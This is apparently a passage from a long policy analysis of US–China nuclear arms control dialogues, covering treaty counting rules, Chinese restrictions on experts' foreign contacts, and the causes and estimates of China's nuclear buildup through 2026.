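New START counted the warheads on deployed long-range missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber. It did not count warheads in storage or on land-based missiles with ranges under 5,500 kilometers. China has traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles, and it has many shorter-range missiles. Suppose a country without bombers has 300 warheads, with 200 in storage, 60 on shorter-range missiles and 40 on long-range ones. The treaty would count only the 40 on long-range missiles. Limiting those would do little for Washington, while limiting all 300 would probably require inspectors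 to enter the storage sites.

American officials offered no alternative in public. In August 2020 two journalists asked Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, what a wider agreement would cover, and he said he "won't be able to get into the details". Roberts also found that Washington had not worked out an approach to arms control that might attract China by addressing some of its concerns. This suggests that Billingslea had little to share, rather than that he was saving a proposal for negotiations, as an envoy reasonably might.

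The complaint about counting rules doesn't apply to the earlier years, because China also did not accept the Obama administration's invitation, which required no counting rule.

Jiang's criticism is broader. Washington wanted to discuss nuclear weapons separately from other disputes, as it had with Moscow. But Jiang writes that "China is not the Soviet Union" and treats security as a whole, so nuclear talks can't make much progress while the two countries are divided over trade and Taiwan. Zhu reports that in military talks in 2017, PLA officials proposed a dialogue on strategic stability that would also cover politics, economics and technology. The Americans rejected it because they wanted a narrower agenda.

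They had good reason to worry about such a broad agenda. Quarrels over Taiwan have repeatedly stopped official talks, and tying nuclear weapons to other disputes makes such stoppages more likely. Some Chinese strategists came to agree. According to Santoro and Gromoll, they said at the small Beijing meeting in autumn 2019 that a primary goal should be to insulate the nuclear relationship from the wider rivalry.

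Even so, turning down the PLA's offer was probably a mistake. Washington had spent more than a decade trying to get Chinese officers into official talks on strategic stability, and it had little to lose from a first session on a vague agenda. But Zhu gives few details, so the offer may have been less firm than it sounds.

### Inviting China in public

Li Bin also thought the 2020 invitation was badly prepared. He argued that experts from the two countries should have discussed the idea first, so that the Americans could explain how China would fit into the negotiations. Instead, the two governments sent each other messages through "big diplomatic gestures". He also couldn't tell why the Trump administration had changed US policy on including China. He recalled that American experts had previously not wanted it in such negotiations because taking part would raise China's nuclear status.

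The US tone did not help. In May 2020, Billingslea said that the United States knew how to win arms races and "spend the adversary into oblivion". War on the Rocks, an online defense publication, describes his comment as an attempt to get China's attention and explain the consequences of staying away from talks. Li had warned in 2011 that pressing China to move faster than it was ready to would not work and might make matters worse.

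American officials could reply that they had tried patience for years under Obama. Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control ambassador, recalls that the Chinese kept saying the time was not ripe, but the Americans never understood why not or when it would be. By 2016 one American participant was warning that "patience is giving way to skepticism".

Neither approach had produced a lasting official dialogue by 2020, so the record doesn't show that a quieter invitation would have succeeded. Billingslea's remark was still poorly timed. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had formally ended the unofficial dialogue, which was Washington's best channel for the preparation Li Bin wanted.

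The United States has continued to issue public invitations to talks. According to Sputnik, the White House announced in late September 2026 that Trump had called for three-way arms control talks during Xi's visit. On October 15 the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that consultations were possible but that the United States first had to create the right conditions, especially by respecting China's key interests.

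### Seeking reassurance without changing policy

Chinese critics say that Washington asked for assurances about China's future arsenal, offered little in return and discounted the assurance China did give, its no-first-use pledge. Kulacki said at the 2011 Carnegie Endowment event that Chinese participants resented American doubts about the pledge and attributed them to "hegemonic arrogance". He compared the two sides to "chickens talking with ducks", a Chinese expression for people who talk past each other.

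The Brookings essay finds it contradictory that Washington asked to discuss strategic stability while working on ways to limit the damage China could do in retaliation. Earlier, after George W. Bush took office in 2001, his administration had asked the organizers of a regular US–China arms control conference to remove strategic stability from the agenda.

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, noticed a more recent shift. In an article translated in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* (Thomas), he writes that American scholars in earlier dialogues had said the United States could accept vulnerability to China but not announce it. At the 2024 Shanghai meeting, a well-known American scholar said the United States could accept retaliation by a few warheads but not by dozens or hundreds, which would be an "existential threat". This made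 Liu Chong ask whether Washington wanted to keep the option of attacking first. The remark would be a significant retreat from what senior American delegates had said before, though one scholar's remark is not US policy.

Roberts largely concedes the general charge: "U.S. policy has not been adaptive to insights gained in these meetings." His admission carries weight because he had helped make that policy at the Pentagon. He adds that Washington seemed to be losing interest in reassuring China at all. He also points to a change in US law, which since 1999 had called for a defense against "limited" missile attack. Congress deleted the word "limited", in 2018 by his account, and Chinese experts concluded that the old assurance about missile defense no longer held.

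In Washington's defense, Santoro and Gromoll say that the United States did not change its nuclear posture toward China while it was asking for official talks, and made adjustments only because of North Korea. Roberts similarly argues that for about two decades after the Cold War, China's actions did not alter American plans for nuclear modernization or homeland missile defense. On this view, the United States was showing restraint, which is a reasonable point about its intentions, but China was judging what American forces could do.

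Jiang's claim that the United States "never took Chinese concerns seriously" goes too far, and some of Jiang's own examples count against it. The Clinton administration agreed with China that neither country would target the other with nuclear weapons. The Obama and Biden administrations both considered declaring that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter or answer a nuclear attack, but Japan and other allies objected. Washington heard China's concerns but gave more weight to its allies. China didn't adapt much either, as its response to American warnings about mixing nuclear and conventional missiles showed. Dunn blames both countries for missing chances to reassure each other, for example over the American missile defense system in South Korea.

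Jiang also suggests that Washington could acknowledge mutual vulnerability indirectly, without provoking Congress or America's allies, if the two presidents jointly reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump and Xi endorsed that sentence with Putin at Shenzhen a few months later. However, the five-power statement of 2022, which Liu Chong credits to China's initiative, had included the same sentence, and Chinese requests for an explicit acknowledgement continued.

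### Penalizing the participants

In 2018, the United States sanctioned the PLA's weapons development department for buying Russian arms, and the sanctions included visa bans. According to the Brookings essay, the department and its units were an important source of knowledge and people for the dialogues. Yao and Li Bin also say that American border officials harassed Chinese participants, and Yao says this made them less keen to attend.

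The essay also says that in the early 1990s, China showed American scientists around its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site. The United States had indicated that it would receive Chinese scientists at its Nevada test site, but then refused. The essay doesn't give Washington's reasons, but says the refusal left Chinese organizers worried that the US government might block reciprocal cooperation again. That history is relevant now that the two governments have discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites.

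The sanctions made it harder to meet the people Washington most wanted to reach, and travel problems may have kept the Rocket Force away from Hawaii in 2019. American officials could fairly say that the sanctions were punishment for an arms purchase, not for taking part in a dialogue.

Travel problems can't explain why the meetings in Beijing stopped, since Chinese participants didn't need American visas to attend them. Postponing the 2018 meeting over the sanctions was a political protest. American policy therefore probably reduced Chinese attendance in Hawaii, but the Chinese government decided not to host.

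### Where the critics disagree, and what some blame on Beijing

Chinese analysts disagree most about the Cold War model. Jiang thinks it is unsuitable for China. Liu Chong is just as critical of the Americans at Shanghai, but he cites the US–Soviet theory of strategic stability as proof that even adversaries can develop a shared way of analyzing their problems. He argues that the two superpowers would probably not have signed their missile treaties without it. Zhu likewise wants Chinese officers and diplomats to study Washington's talks with Moscow, while allowing for differences in arsenals and strategic culture.

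The Brookings essay describes a related split between two schools. One, which it associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University, defines strategic stability by the whole relationship, with nuclear weapons as only one factor. The other, which includes the essay's author and the military scholar Lu Yin, uses the narrow meaning that Americans prefer, so that meaning is not simply one Washington tried to impose. But the essay says the broad school has wide influence among academics and foreign policy practitioners, while the narrow school has less academic influence. American participants may therefore have agreed more easily with the experts they met than they would have with the officials those experts had to persuade.

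Some critics also fault China's handling of the talks. Zhu writes that China has little experience of strategic stability talks, and that military reforms and personnel changes have put new PLA officials in charge who lack a deep understanding of the basic concepts. Zhu also warns that interrupting a dialogue because of outside events can damage stability. Zhu does not say who is to blame, but the article appeared five months after Beijing suspended the official consultations.

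In January 2020, Tong Zhao, a Chinese analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that helping to preserve US–Russian arms control would be "worth serious Chinese efforts" because its collapse would leave China with larger security problems (Zhao 2020). That September he wrote that China's arms control experts were scattered and lacked a strong voice, so even a symbolic endorsement from Xi could help start a debate that China needed (Zhao 2020). More recently, he has urged both Beijing and Washington to examine the downsides of their own policies more rigorously instead of assuming the worst about each other.

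These explanations call for different remedies. If Jiang is right, Washington has to move first by acknowledging mutual vulnerability. If Zhu and Zhao are right, an American concession might bring Chinese officials to the table, but Beijing would still need people who know the subject and have Xi's permission to discuss it.

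## Chinese participation in unofficial dialogues under Xi Jinping

Chinese experts have long needed permission to discuss nuclear weapons with Americans. In 1988 even Zhu Guangya, who led the weapons program, needed clearance from the Central Military Commission. Since Xi took power in 2012, Chinese authorities have extended their controls to more people and more kinds of contact, and American visa and border checks have added obstacles. Unofficial nuclear meetings have continued, but their organizers no longer report that serving Chinese missile officers attend.

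### What a participant needs

The best public evidence about approvals comes from universities, especially from Jia Qingguo, a former dean of international studies at Peking University. In March 2021 he proposed loosening the rules to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a government advisory body on which he sits. *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'*, in the South China Morning Post, quotes him as saying that controls had "gone beyond a reasonable limit". Experts needed senior approval to attend conferences abroad, and some institutes also required approval for meeting foreign counterparts inside China. Some required two people to approve such a meeting, asked for a detailed report afterwards, and did not let an expert meet the same foreigners more than twice a year. That limit would barely have allowed the old Track 1.5 schedule of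 one round in Beijing and one in Hawaii.

A Peking University notice issued on August 20, 2020, and translated by HRIC (2020), a human rights group based in New York, told staff and students to apply for permission at least 15 days before joining an online conference with a foreign host. Applicants had to supply the agenda, list all the organizers and participants, and describe their own role, according to the Washington Examiner's *China cracks down on foreign-hosted online conferences*. An American organizer who changes the agenda a week before the event could therefore lose the Chinese speakers.

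The rules for serving officers and weapons scientists are less public and almost certainly stricter. Even Jia, who wanted to exempt most scholars from case-by-case approval, would have kept it for people with access to confidential information. They include most of the people American nuclear specialists want to meet.

### How the controls grew

Some of the controls predate Xi's rule. According to the Deccan Herald's *China tightens leash on foreign travel for govt employees*, senior officials and people who handle state secrets have had to report foreign travel in advance since 2003, and border officers receive their names. Six universities gained the power to approve their own international conferences in 2001 but lost it in 2007. The Track 1.5 dialogue began and flourished under this system, so the need for approval alone can't explain the later decline.

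Under Xi, the authorities tightened the system in several steps:

- From 2016, the education ministry strictly enforced a requirement that academics get university approval for all overseas trips and collaborations, according to The China Project's *Chinese government pressures scholars to withdraw from online panels at international conference*.
- In 2020, Peking University applied similar rules to online events. Scholars in mainland China told Times Higher Education, for *Elite Chinese institution puts limits on joining foreign webinars* (2020), that this was no major shift.
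- In March 2022, security and education officials stopped at least five scholars from joining online sessions of a conference in Honolulu, according to GPB's *China tightens restrictions and bars scholars from international conferences*, a report from American public radio.
- In 2023, the Communist Party made it a disciplinary offense for members to quietly change the itinerary of a private trip abroad after getting approval, according to South China Morning Post's *China's expanding travel curbs are cutting off more state workers*.
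- By August 2025, travel limits covered teachers, nurses and even retirees, and many state employees had to hand their passports to their employers, according to Verma (2025), who summarizes a New York Times report.

A revised counter-espionage law also took effect in July 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision* says the law sets broad criteria for what counts as a state secret and calls on the public to report suspicious activity. Zhou's *Confusion over China's spy laws could be deterring foreign students* reports that in March 2024 Jia complained that the government had still not issued detailed rules for applying such laws, which was causing confusion. Jia was concerned about foreign students, but a Chinese expert who explains nuclear policy to Americans faces similar uncertainty about what is safe to say. None of these accounts describes a case against a participant in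 a nuclear dialogue, so the law's effect on participants is only a reasonable inference.

That same month, Jia sent the advisory body another proposal, which the newsletter writer Zichen Wang translated in *Jia Qingguo calls on Beijing to relax control to encourage non-govt efforts*. Jia explained that the system tends to refuse exchanges because a leader gets no praise for approving hundreds of successful ones but takes the blame if one goes wrong. Attendance can therefore fall without anyone in Beijing deciding to boycott the Americans. Jia also objected to excessive restrictions on retired officials, who know the policies and can speak more freely than serving ones. Retired generals and ambassadors had been among the most valuable Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue.

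### Fewer senior officers

The fall in Chinese participants' seniority is well documented, although mostly by Americans. Santoro writes that their rank and quality declined sharply from 2018, and that much of the funding dried up as a result. In the volume Roberts edited, Yao says that Washington gave declining senior participation as one of its reasons for ending the dialogue, and she doesn't dispute this.

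Approval rules are probably not the main reason Beijing sent fewer senior people. The US sanctioned the PLA's weapons development department in 2018, and much of the deterioration in relations also dates from that year, but no known change to the rules does. The approval system did make it easy to send fewer senior people once Beijing wanted to, or once nobody wanted to be responsible for sending them.

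The purges in China's armed forces came too late to have started the decline. In July 2023 Xi replaced the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar with officers from the navy and air force. That December, the advisory body to which Jia belongs removed three executives of state arms companies. In June 2024 the Party expelled two former defense ministers: Wei Fenghe, the Rocket Force's first commander, and Li Shangfu, who had run the weapons development department when the United States sanctioned it. By October 2025 the Party had also expelled the naval officer Xi had put in charge of the Rocket Force.

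This turnover has removed people who knew the subject, and may explain some of the inexperience that Zhu of the Grandview Institution saw among the PLA's new officials. The remaining officers may also avoid Americans because any past contact could look suspicious in an investigation, but this is speculation. The published accusations against Wei and Li centered on bribery, and no organizer of a nuclear dialogue has said that a Chinese officer stayed away because of the purges.

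### Candor before and after 2017

Scripted remarks were also common in the dialogue's first rounds, years before Xi took power, and some of the frankest Chinese statements, such as the 2016 disclosure of the PLA's orders on arms control, came in his first term. Candor seems to have depended more on the state of US–China relations and how well the participants knew one another than on who led the Party.

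By 2020 participants were more cautious. Roberts reports that experts from both countries mentioned professional and sometimes personal risks in taking part. He also observes that Chinese experts, like American ones, sometimes struggled with how much to present the party line rather than their own opinion.

There is good evidence that Chinese scholars could still speak freely in 2023. Kennedy and Yu (2024), of CSIS and Peking University respectively, describe two closed conferences on rebuilding scholarly ties. In early July 2023, just as China's revised counter-espionage law took effect, 12 American scholars met 17 Chinese scholars in Beijing. Twelve scholars from Chinese institutions went to Washington in October. Kennedy and Yu report that participants made few remarks merely to be politically correct, and that they disagreed as often within their own delegations as with the other side.

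That is a favorable case, because scholars in both countries wanted more exchanges and the two authors had organized the meetings. Talking about visas and research access is also much less dangerous than discussing the nuclear arsenal. The example shows that the new law did not silence Chinese scholars in general, but it is weak evidence of what a missile officer could say.

### The American share of the problem

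Yao and Li Bin complained of US sanctions and airport harassment. Yao writes that US visas also became harder to get, that those who did get in faced new security restrictions, and that participants began to worry about their personal security. Neither gives numbers, so it is unclear how many people the United States kept away.

The problem extends beyond nuclear experts. China Focus' *U.S. Risks Losing China Expertise as Exchanges Decline, Report Warns* reports that some American states have passed laws restricting or banning exchanges, forcing public universities to cancel programs. It quotes Zongyou Wei of Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that normal exchanges would remain "extremely difficult" unless Washington changed policies such as visa limits. CSIS's *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling*, the volume Kennedy and Yu introduced, says "over-securitization" of the whole relationship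 has held back scholarly ties.

American border officials and Chinese approvers can make each other's restrictions worse. If officials question a Chinese scholar for hours at an American airport, the leader who approved the trip has to explain the incident and, according to Jia, will be less likely to approve the next one. Holding meetings in China avoids this problem. The 2024 Shanghai meeting and the main nuclear dialogues of 2025 and 2026 all took place there. Meetings in China still require Chinese permission, and they give Americans fewer chances to meet Chinese experts away from their institutions.

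### The dialogues that continued

Recent meetings show that Beijing has not closed unofficial channels entirely. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach 2026) describes one that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences held. The Nuclear Threat Initiative held two more in 2026 and describes the first in *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving*.

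| Meeting | Who met | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, strategic stability | A delegation led by Steven Miller of Harvard; the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and its guests | Suggestions for missile launch notices and for managing incidents at sea and in space |
| July 2026, nuclear security | NTI; the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association; China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center | Agreement that humans should stay involved in all AI decisions at nuclear facilities, and that small reactors need extra protection |
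| November 2026, accidental or unauthorized nuclear use | Former US officials and NTI staff; Chinese experts and former officials | Work on principles for checking nuclear weapon systems for weaknesses |

The most informative statement about China's arsenal came at the July 2025 dialogue, where Chinese participants said the current perception was that their existing force was too small even for minimum deterrence, given regional security. In Shanghai 16 months earlier, Chinese participants had insisted that nothing had changed. The two statements are compatible if China kept its strategy but concluded that the strategy needed more warheads. The 2025 statement is much more useful to an American official, because the participants at least acknowledged that China meant its arsenal to grow. Miller's delegation discussed the meetings with staff at the US embassy in Beijing and briefed two State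 Department offices after returning home.

The Americans were also more willing to criticize their own government. They acknowledged that Golden Dome could be destabilizing, and worried that the US and Israeli strikes in June 2025 might push Iran to build a nuclear weapon. Peach records no comparable criticism of Chinese policy by the Chinese participants, and no argument among them like the one in 2008 over no-first-use. This suggests less room for open disagreement, but a short public summary is weak evidence. An organizer who wanted the same participants to get permission again would have good reason to leave out an argument among them.

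The nuclear security dialogue is the best evidence that Beijing restricts what experts discuss more than whether they meet. It has met several times since 2018, when the Chinese side postponed the larger Track 1.5 meeting. Both Chinese partners have state ties. Santoro describes the arms control association as affiliated with the Foreign Ministry, and the technology center runs the training facility the two governments built together. The experts can discuss guards, smuggling and reactor design without revealing anything about China's weapons. In *Chinese academics 'pressured' into conference withdrawal*, Steve Tsang, a China specialist in London, told Times Higher Education that Xi's government had steadily tightened control over contacts between Western scholars and Chinese scholars outside science and engineering. Beijing may therefore find a technical agenda easier to approve.

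The November 2026 meeting is a harder test, because it concerned nuclear weapons themselves. Wormuth, a former secretary of the army, led an American team that included Rebecca Hersman, a former director of DTRA, the old dialogue's sponsor. APLN and the Grandview Institution were partners. The participants discussed how to encourage governments to review their weapon systems, and how AI might create new nuclear risks. This was the third round, so Beijing had allowed these meetings more than once. But NTI names no Chinese participants and reports no agreed text or commitment by either government to review its weapon systems.

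### What an approved message is worth

Tight control has one advantage for Americans, because Chinese experts who can say only what their superiors have cleared are a better guide to official policy. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, reported an increasingly clear message from Chinese officials that the two countries had to stabilize their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. An American who heard this at a dialogue and believed it would have predicted fairly accurately what happened in 2026, when Trump and Xi worked on the wider relationship before promising a dialogue on nuclear risks.

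But Americans could learn that much without a dialogue, since Chinese officials were saying it themselves. The old meetings were most valuable when Chinese participants said things that no ministry was likely to have approved, such as that destroying American satellites would calm a war. The Americans could correct that idea only because someone had said it. Foreigners also have trouble telling official remarks from personal ones, so even an approved message is less useful as a signal.

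Controlled participants are probably best at testing wording and passing on messages. Some institutes require them to write reports, which at least give someone in the Chinese system a written account of American arguments. But an expert whose report goes to the person who decides on their next trip has reason to leave out anything that person won't like.

Requiring Chinese experts to get permission to meet Americans may hurt Beijing more than Washington. Jia argued in *Have good academic exchanges and tell good Chinese stories* (2021) that experts need regular contact with foreigners to understand events abroad and give the government sound advice. According to the South China Morning Post, some critics said that Donald Trump's trade policies had surprised China's leaders, who had failed to see how far opinion in Washington had turned against China. Misreading American nuclear intentions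 in a similar way would be much more dangerous, and the experts best able to correct such a mistake are among those who need the most permission to meet Americans.

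## China's nuclear buildup as a test of the dialogues

While Chinese experts were finding it harder to get permission to discuss nuclear weapons, China was expanding its arsenal faster than any other nuclear-armed country. For years its experts had told Americans that China wanted a "lean and effective" force and would not seek parity with the United States. The buildup raises doubts about how much the Americans had learned from them.

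### From the low 200s to about 620 warheads

The Pentagon reports to Congress every year on China's military. Kristensen and colleagues list what the reports have said about the nuclear stockpile.

| Report | What the Pentagon said |
|---|---|
| 2020 | A stockpile in the low 200s |
| 2021 | Perhaps 700 deliverable warheads by 2027 and as many as 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | More than 400 warheads, and perhaps about 1,500 by 2035 |
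| 2023 | More than 500 warheads; no projection for 2035 |
| 2024 | More than 600 warheads, and over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Still in the low 600s through 2024, because production had slowed; over 1,000 by 2030 |

Researchers outside government started from a higher figure, about 290 warheads in 2019. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimated about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), and their latest figure is about 620. The arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020 by the Pentagon's count and slightly more than doubled since 2019 by the researchers' count.

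In 2021 researchers studying satellite images found that China had been building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts since March 2020. The fields contain 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. China has also been building about 30 silos elsewhere for its older liquid-fuel missiles. By January 2026 China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

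Many of those launchers may be empty. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos, but Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies. In spring 2024, they saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. They think crews were repairing faulty lids, since US intelligence had reported that corruption had left some silos unable to launch missiles properly.

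A missile in a silo can't be hidden or moved. One way to protect it is launch on warning, which means firing it after sensors detect an attack but before the attack arrives. The PLA calls this an "early warning counterstrike". By early 2025 China probably had five early warning satellites. In a November 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. It is unclear from the published account whether the unit had a nuclear role.

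The Pentagon concludes that China intends to adopt launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues think China may only want to be able to disperse or fire its missiles quickly in a crisis, and they see little evidence that it has abandoned no-first-use. China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, separate from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had deployed at most 34 warheads by January 2026. China can't retaliate within minutes using missiles that have no warheads, so it would have to change this practice before it could rely on launch on warning.

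### How analysts arrive at a number

Outsiders cannot count Chinese warheads directly, so analysts use satellite images, military parades and translated PLA texts to work out how many launchers China has, then assume a number of warheads for each. They compare the result with government statements and with estimates of how much plutonium and enriched uranium China has made.

Estimates of China's warheads depend heavily on assumptions about the new silos. The 320 silos in the new fields would account for 320 warheads if each held one, 960 if each held three, and none if they were empty. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Without those, their total would be about 460.

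Agreement between published estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both estimates of 620 come from Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda, who produce the yearbook figure and lead the team behind the other. They warn that government and private analysts often build on each other's numbers, sometimes without readers realizing it.

Projections are even less certain. The Pentagon appears to have extended the 2019 to 2023 growth rate to 2030, but production has since slowed. The yearbook's estimate rose by only about 20 warheads during 2025, and reaching 1,000 by the end of 2030 would take about 76 a year. China probably has enough nuclear material for about 1,000 warheads, but it would need to make more to add another 1,000 by 2035. Two new reactors, which China says are for civilian use, could supply the plutonium.

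Earlier American forecasts were often much too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. In the early years of the dialogue, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the stockpile appeared to be half as large as previously thought.

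Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, makes the opposite criticism, that the Pentagon has a poor record of foreseeing China's growth. Schneider quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". Cotton's claim can't be true of the 1984 and 1999 projections, but the errors in those projections are no reason to dismiss the recent growth, because commercial satellite images show the silos.

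### What Chinese participants had said

| Statement in the unofficial dialogue | Later conduct |
|---|---|
| China did not and would not seek parity | Far fewer warheads than the United States, but more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles |
| Its force was "lean and effective" | The arsenal at least doubled; China never said how large a lean force could be |
| Leaders would improve quality before adding large numbers (2008) | Work on 320 silos from 2020 |
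| China would absorb a nuclear attack, then retaliate | Early warning satellites and drills in rapid launch |
| Modernization would be careful enough to avoid an arms race | Three silo fields under construction at once |
| US missile defense and conventional strike weapons could force China to build more, and it could afford to | It built more; analysts disagree about why |

The denial about parity has held up best. Li Bin repeated it in 2020 in the volume Roberts edited, writing that China had no plan "to develop nuclear parity with the United States". Silo construction was already under way, but even under the Pentagon's highest projection, China would have less than half of today's US stockpile. The denial is less reassuring given the large number of launchers, which China could later load with missiles and warheads.

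The phrase "lean and effective" was always imprecise. Santoro and Gromoll concluded that the size of a lean force was "on a sliding scale" and depended on what the United States did. Roberts recalls Chinese experts debating whether China needed to be able to "rain thousands" of nuclear weapons on the United States, or only to leave Americans unsure whether one might get through. Americans who listened closely to the dialogues would have known that some Chinese experts favored a far larger arsenal.

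The 2008 statement about quality is harder to reconcile with what followed. The participants were reporting a decision by the leaders of the time, so the statement could have been accurate without helping the Americans predict what Xi would do.

### Why China expanded

Kakihara (2026) identifies four schools of thought on why China is expanding its nuclear arsenal. The first holds that China wants to be sure it can retaliate, and the second that it wants a nuclear shield for a regional war. The third emphasizes political motives. The fourth describes a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive measures frighten the other into taking more.

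The desire for a secure second strike explains many features of the buildup. In 2013 Wu Riqiang listed ways to guarantee retaliation, including building many more weapons and keeping silo missiles ready to launch on warning. China has since done the first and may be preparing to do the second. The new silo fields are also deeper inland than almost all its other intercontinental missile bases, beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. That location makes sense for a country worried about the conventional attacks that Chinese participants had described.

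Fravel, Hiim and Trøan studied Chinese-language debates in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023) and found that Chinese strategists increasingly saw American non-nuclear weapons as a threat to China's nuclear forces. The strategists also worried more that the United States might use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war, because the conventional balance there had shifted and Washington was developing lower-yield warheads. China was responding with changes to its forces, including conventional weapons that could attack US missile defenses, but there was limited evidence of a new nuclear strategy. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan argued in *China's misunderstood nuclear expansion* (2023) that American strategy was therefore fueling the buildup.

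Zhao thinks that such military concerns influenced China but were probably not the main cause. In his account, Xi expected the United States to become more hostile as China caught up with it, and believed that a larger arsenal would make Washington accept China's rise. Zhao gives four reasons for doubting a mainly technical explanation:

- American capabilities had improved gradually, and China did not expand its arsenal much after the United States announced a huge missile defense program in 1983 or left the ABM Treaty in 2002.
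- Hundreds of silos are an expensive way to defeat missile defenses, compared with better decoys or missiles that can maneuver.
- Many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the buildup or understand its military purpose.
- When foreigners revealed the silos, Chinese state media called them windmills, and officials later denied any significant expansion. A government reacting to American weapons could have said so and put pressure on Washington.

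The comparison with 1983 and 2002 is suggestive, but China was much poorer then and may not have been able to afford a large response. Silos are a poor response to missile defense alone, but Zhao acknowledges that they can help against a disarming first strike, because an attacker has to destroy all of them. The experts' surprise shows that leaders did not consult them widely, but it is little help in determining what the leaders feared. Beijing has kept its nuclear forces secret for decades, so its denials are weak evidence about its motives.

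Zhao's account explains the speed of the buildup better. China traditionally introduced new weapons a few at a time and then improved them. Building three silo fields at once suggests that leaders wanted a visibly larger force soon, and silos are quicker to build than submarines. Mao set a precedent in 1964, when he chose to test China's first bomb before the country had a usable weapon. Waiting would have been safer, but he thought the main purpose of nuclear weapons was to "scare people".

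Some evidence also supports the idea that China wants a nuclear shield for a regional war. The Pentagon says China is probably developing warheads with yields below ten kilotons, which would suit accurate regional missiles. But Kristensen and colleagues assign only about 100 warheads to regional missiles, and more than 400 to land-based intercontinental missiles. The intercontinental missiles could serve as a shield too, by discouraging the United States from using nuclear weapons over Taiwan. They would also protect China from an unprovoked attack, so we can't tell from their number which purpose China's leaders had in mind.

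The most convincing explanation combines fear of American weapons with Xi's political aims. Fear explains much of what China built, and Xi's aims explain the speed. Both accounts rest on weak evidence about the decision itself. Fravel and colleagues rely on Chinese strategic debates, in which many participants may not have known what leaders were planning. Zhao relies heavily on Xi's speeches, whose wording is often vague. Zhao also accepts in his 2026 report that a security dilemma drives part of the competition, but he wants more attention to the differences in perception behind it.

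### When leaders probably decided

No public document records a decision to expand. Zhao reconstructs the timing mainly from Xi's instructions and changes in the missile force:

- In December 2012, soon after taking power, Xi told the Second Artillery to build a "powerful" missile force. Earlier leaders had rarely used that word for its goal.
- In 2014 an article by a professor at the missile force's command college indicated that China was considering important changes to its nuclear plans.
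- In December 2015 Xi made the force a full military service and renamed it the Rocket Force.
- In 2016 he visited its headquarters and told it to "expedite the pace of development". Zhao thinks this visit was probably a key moment in the decision to expand.
- In March 2021 Xi told military delegates to "accelerate" work on China's strategic deterrent, as relations with the West worsened.

China's leaders must have approved the silo fields before construction began in March 2020, so the 2021 instruction may have sped up the buildup but did not start it. Most likely, they decided in general terms between 2012 and 2016 to build a much stronger force, approved the silos by early 2020, and accelerated the buildup over the next year or so. If so, they were planning the expansion while the Track 1.5 dialogue was still running.

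### Whether the talks misled the Americans, warned them or made no difference

Showing that the talks misled the Americans would require evidence that Chinese participants knew about the expansion and hid it, and that Washington believed them. Some participants may have known, since missile officers kept attending for several years after Xi gave the Second Artillery its new instructions. But there is no public evidence that any particular participant lied, and many of the civilian experts seem to have believed what they said. According to Zhao, senior Chinese experts were still arguing that China's deterrent was largely credible shortly before the silos were discovered. Many learned of the buildup from foreign researchers, and some general security specialists dismissed the reports as Western disinformation.

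US officials also had doubts about the Chinese assurances. Rumsfeld worried about a Chinese "sprint to parity" as early as 2002, and by 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency was predicting faster growth in China's arsenal.

The Chinese experts may still have misled the Americans unintentionally. Roberts reports that they regarded China's nuclear strategy as deeply ingrained and likely to last. When his account was published in December 2020, the silos had been under construction for nine months. Roberts did not take the experts' view as settled, and wrote that the growth of the arsenal raised doubts about whether China still put quality ahead of quantity.

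The claim that a warning in the talks went unheeded has better direct evidence, because Chinese participants repeatedly said that American missile defenses and conventional weapons could force China to build more nuclear weapons. The warning was a missed opportunity only if it came before China decided to expand its arsenal and the American programs were an important cause of that decision. Many of the warnings were early enough. Whether the American programs were an important cause depends on whether Fravel and colleagues or Zhao is closer to the truth. If Xi mainly wanted political weight, limits on American interceptors might have changed little.

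The warnings were also easy to discount. They didn't include a number of warheads or a date, and the participants who gave them had an obvious interest in discouraging American missile defenses. The US government heard the warnings but chose to keep building defenses against North Korea. In autumn 2019, Chinese academics warned, in a seemingly coordinated way, that China might adjust the size of its force. Beijing may have authorized this hint, but silo construction began only a few months later, probably too soon for an American response to stop it.

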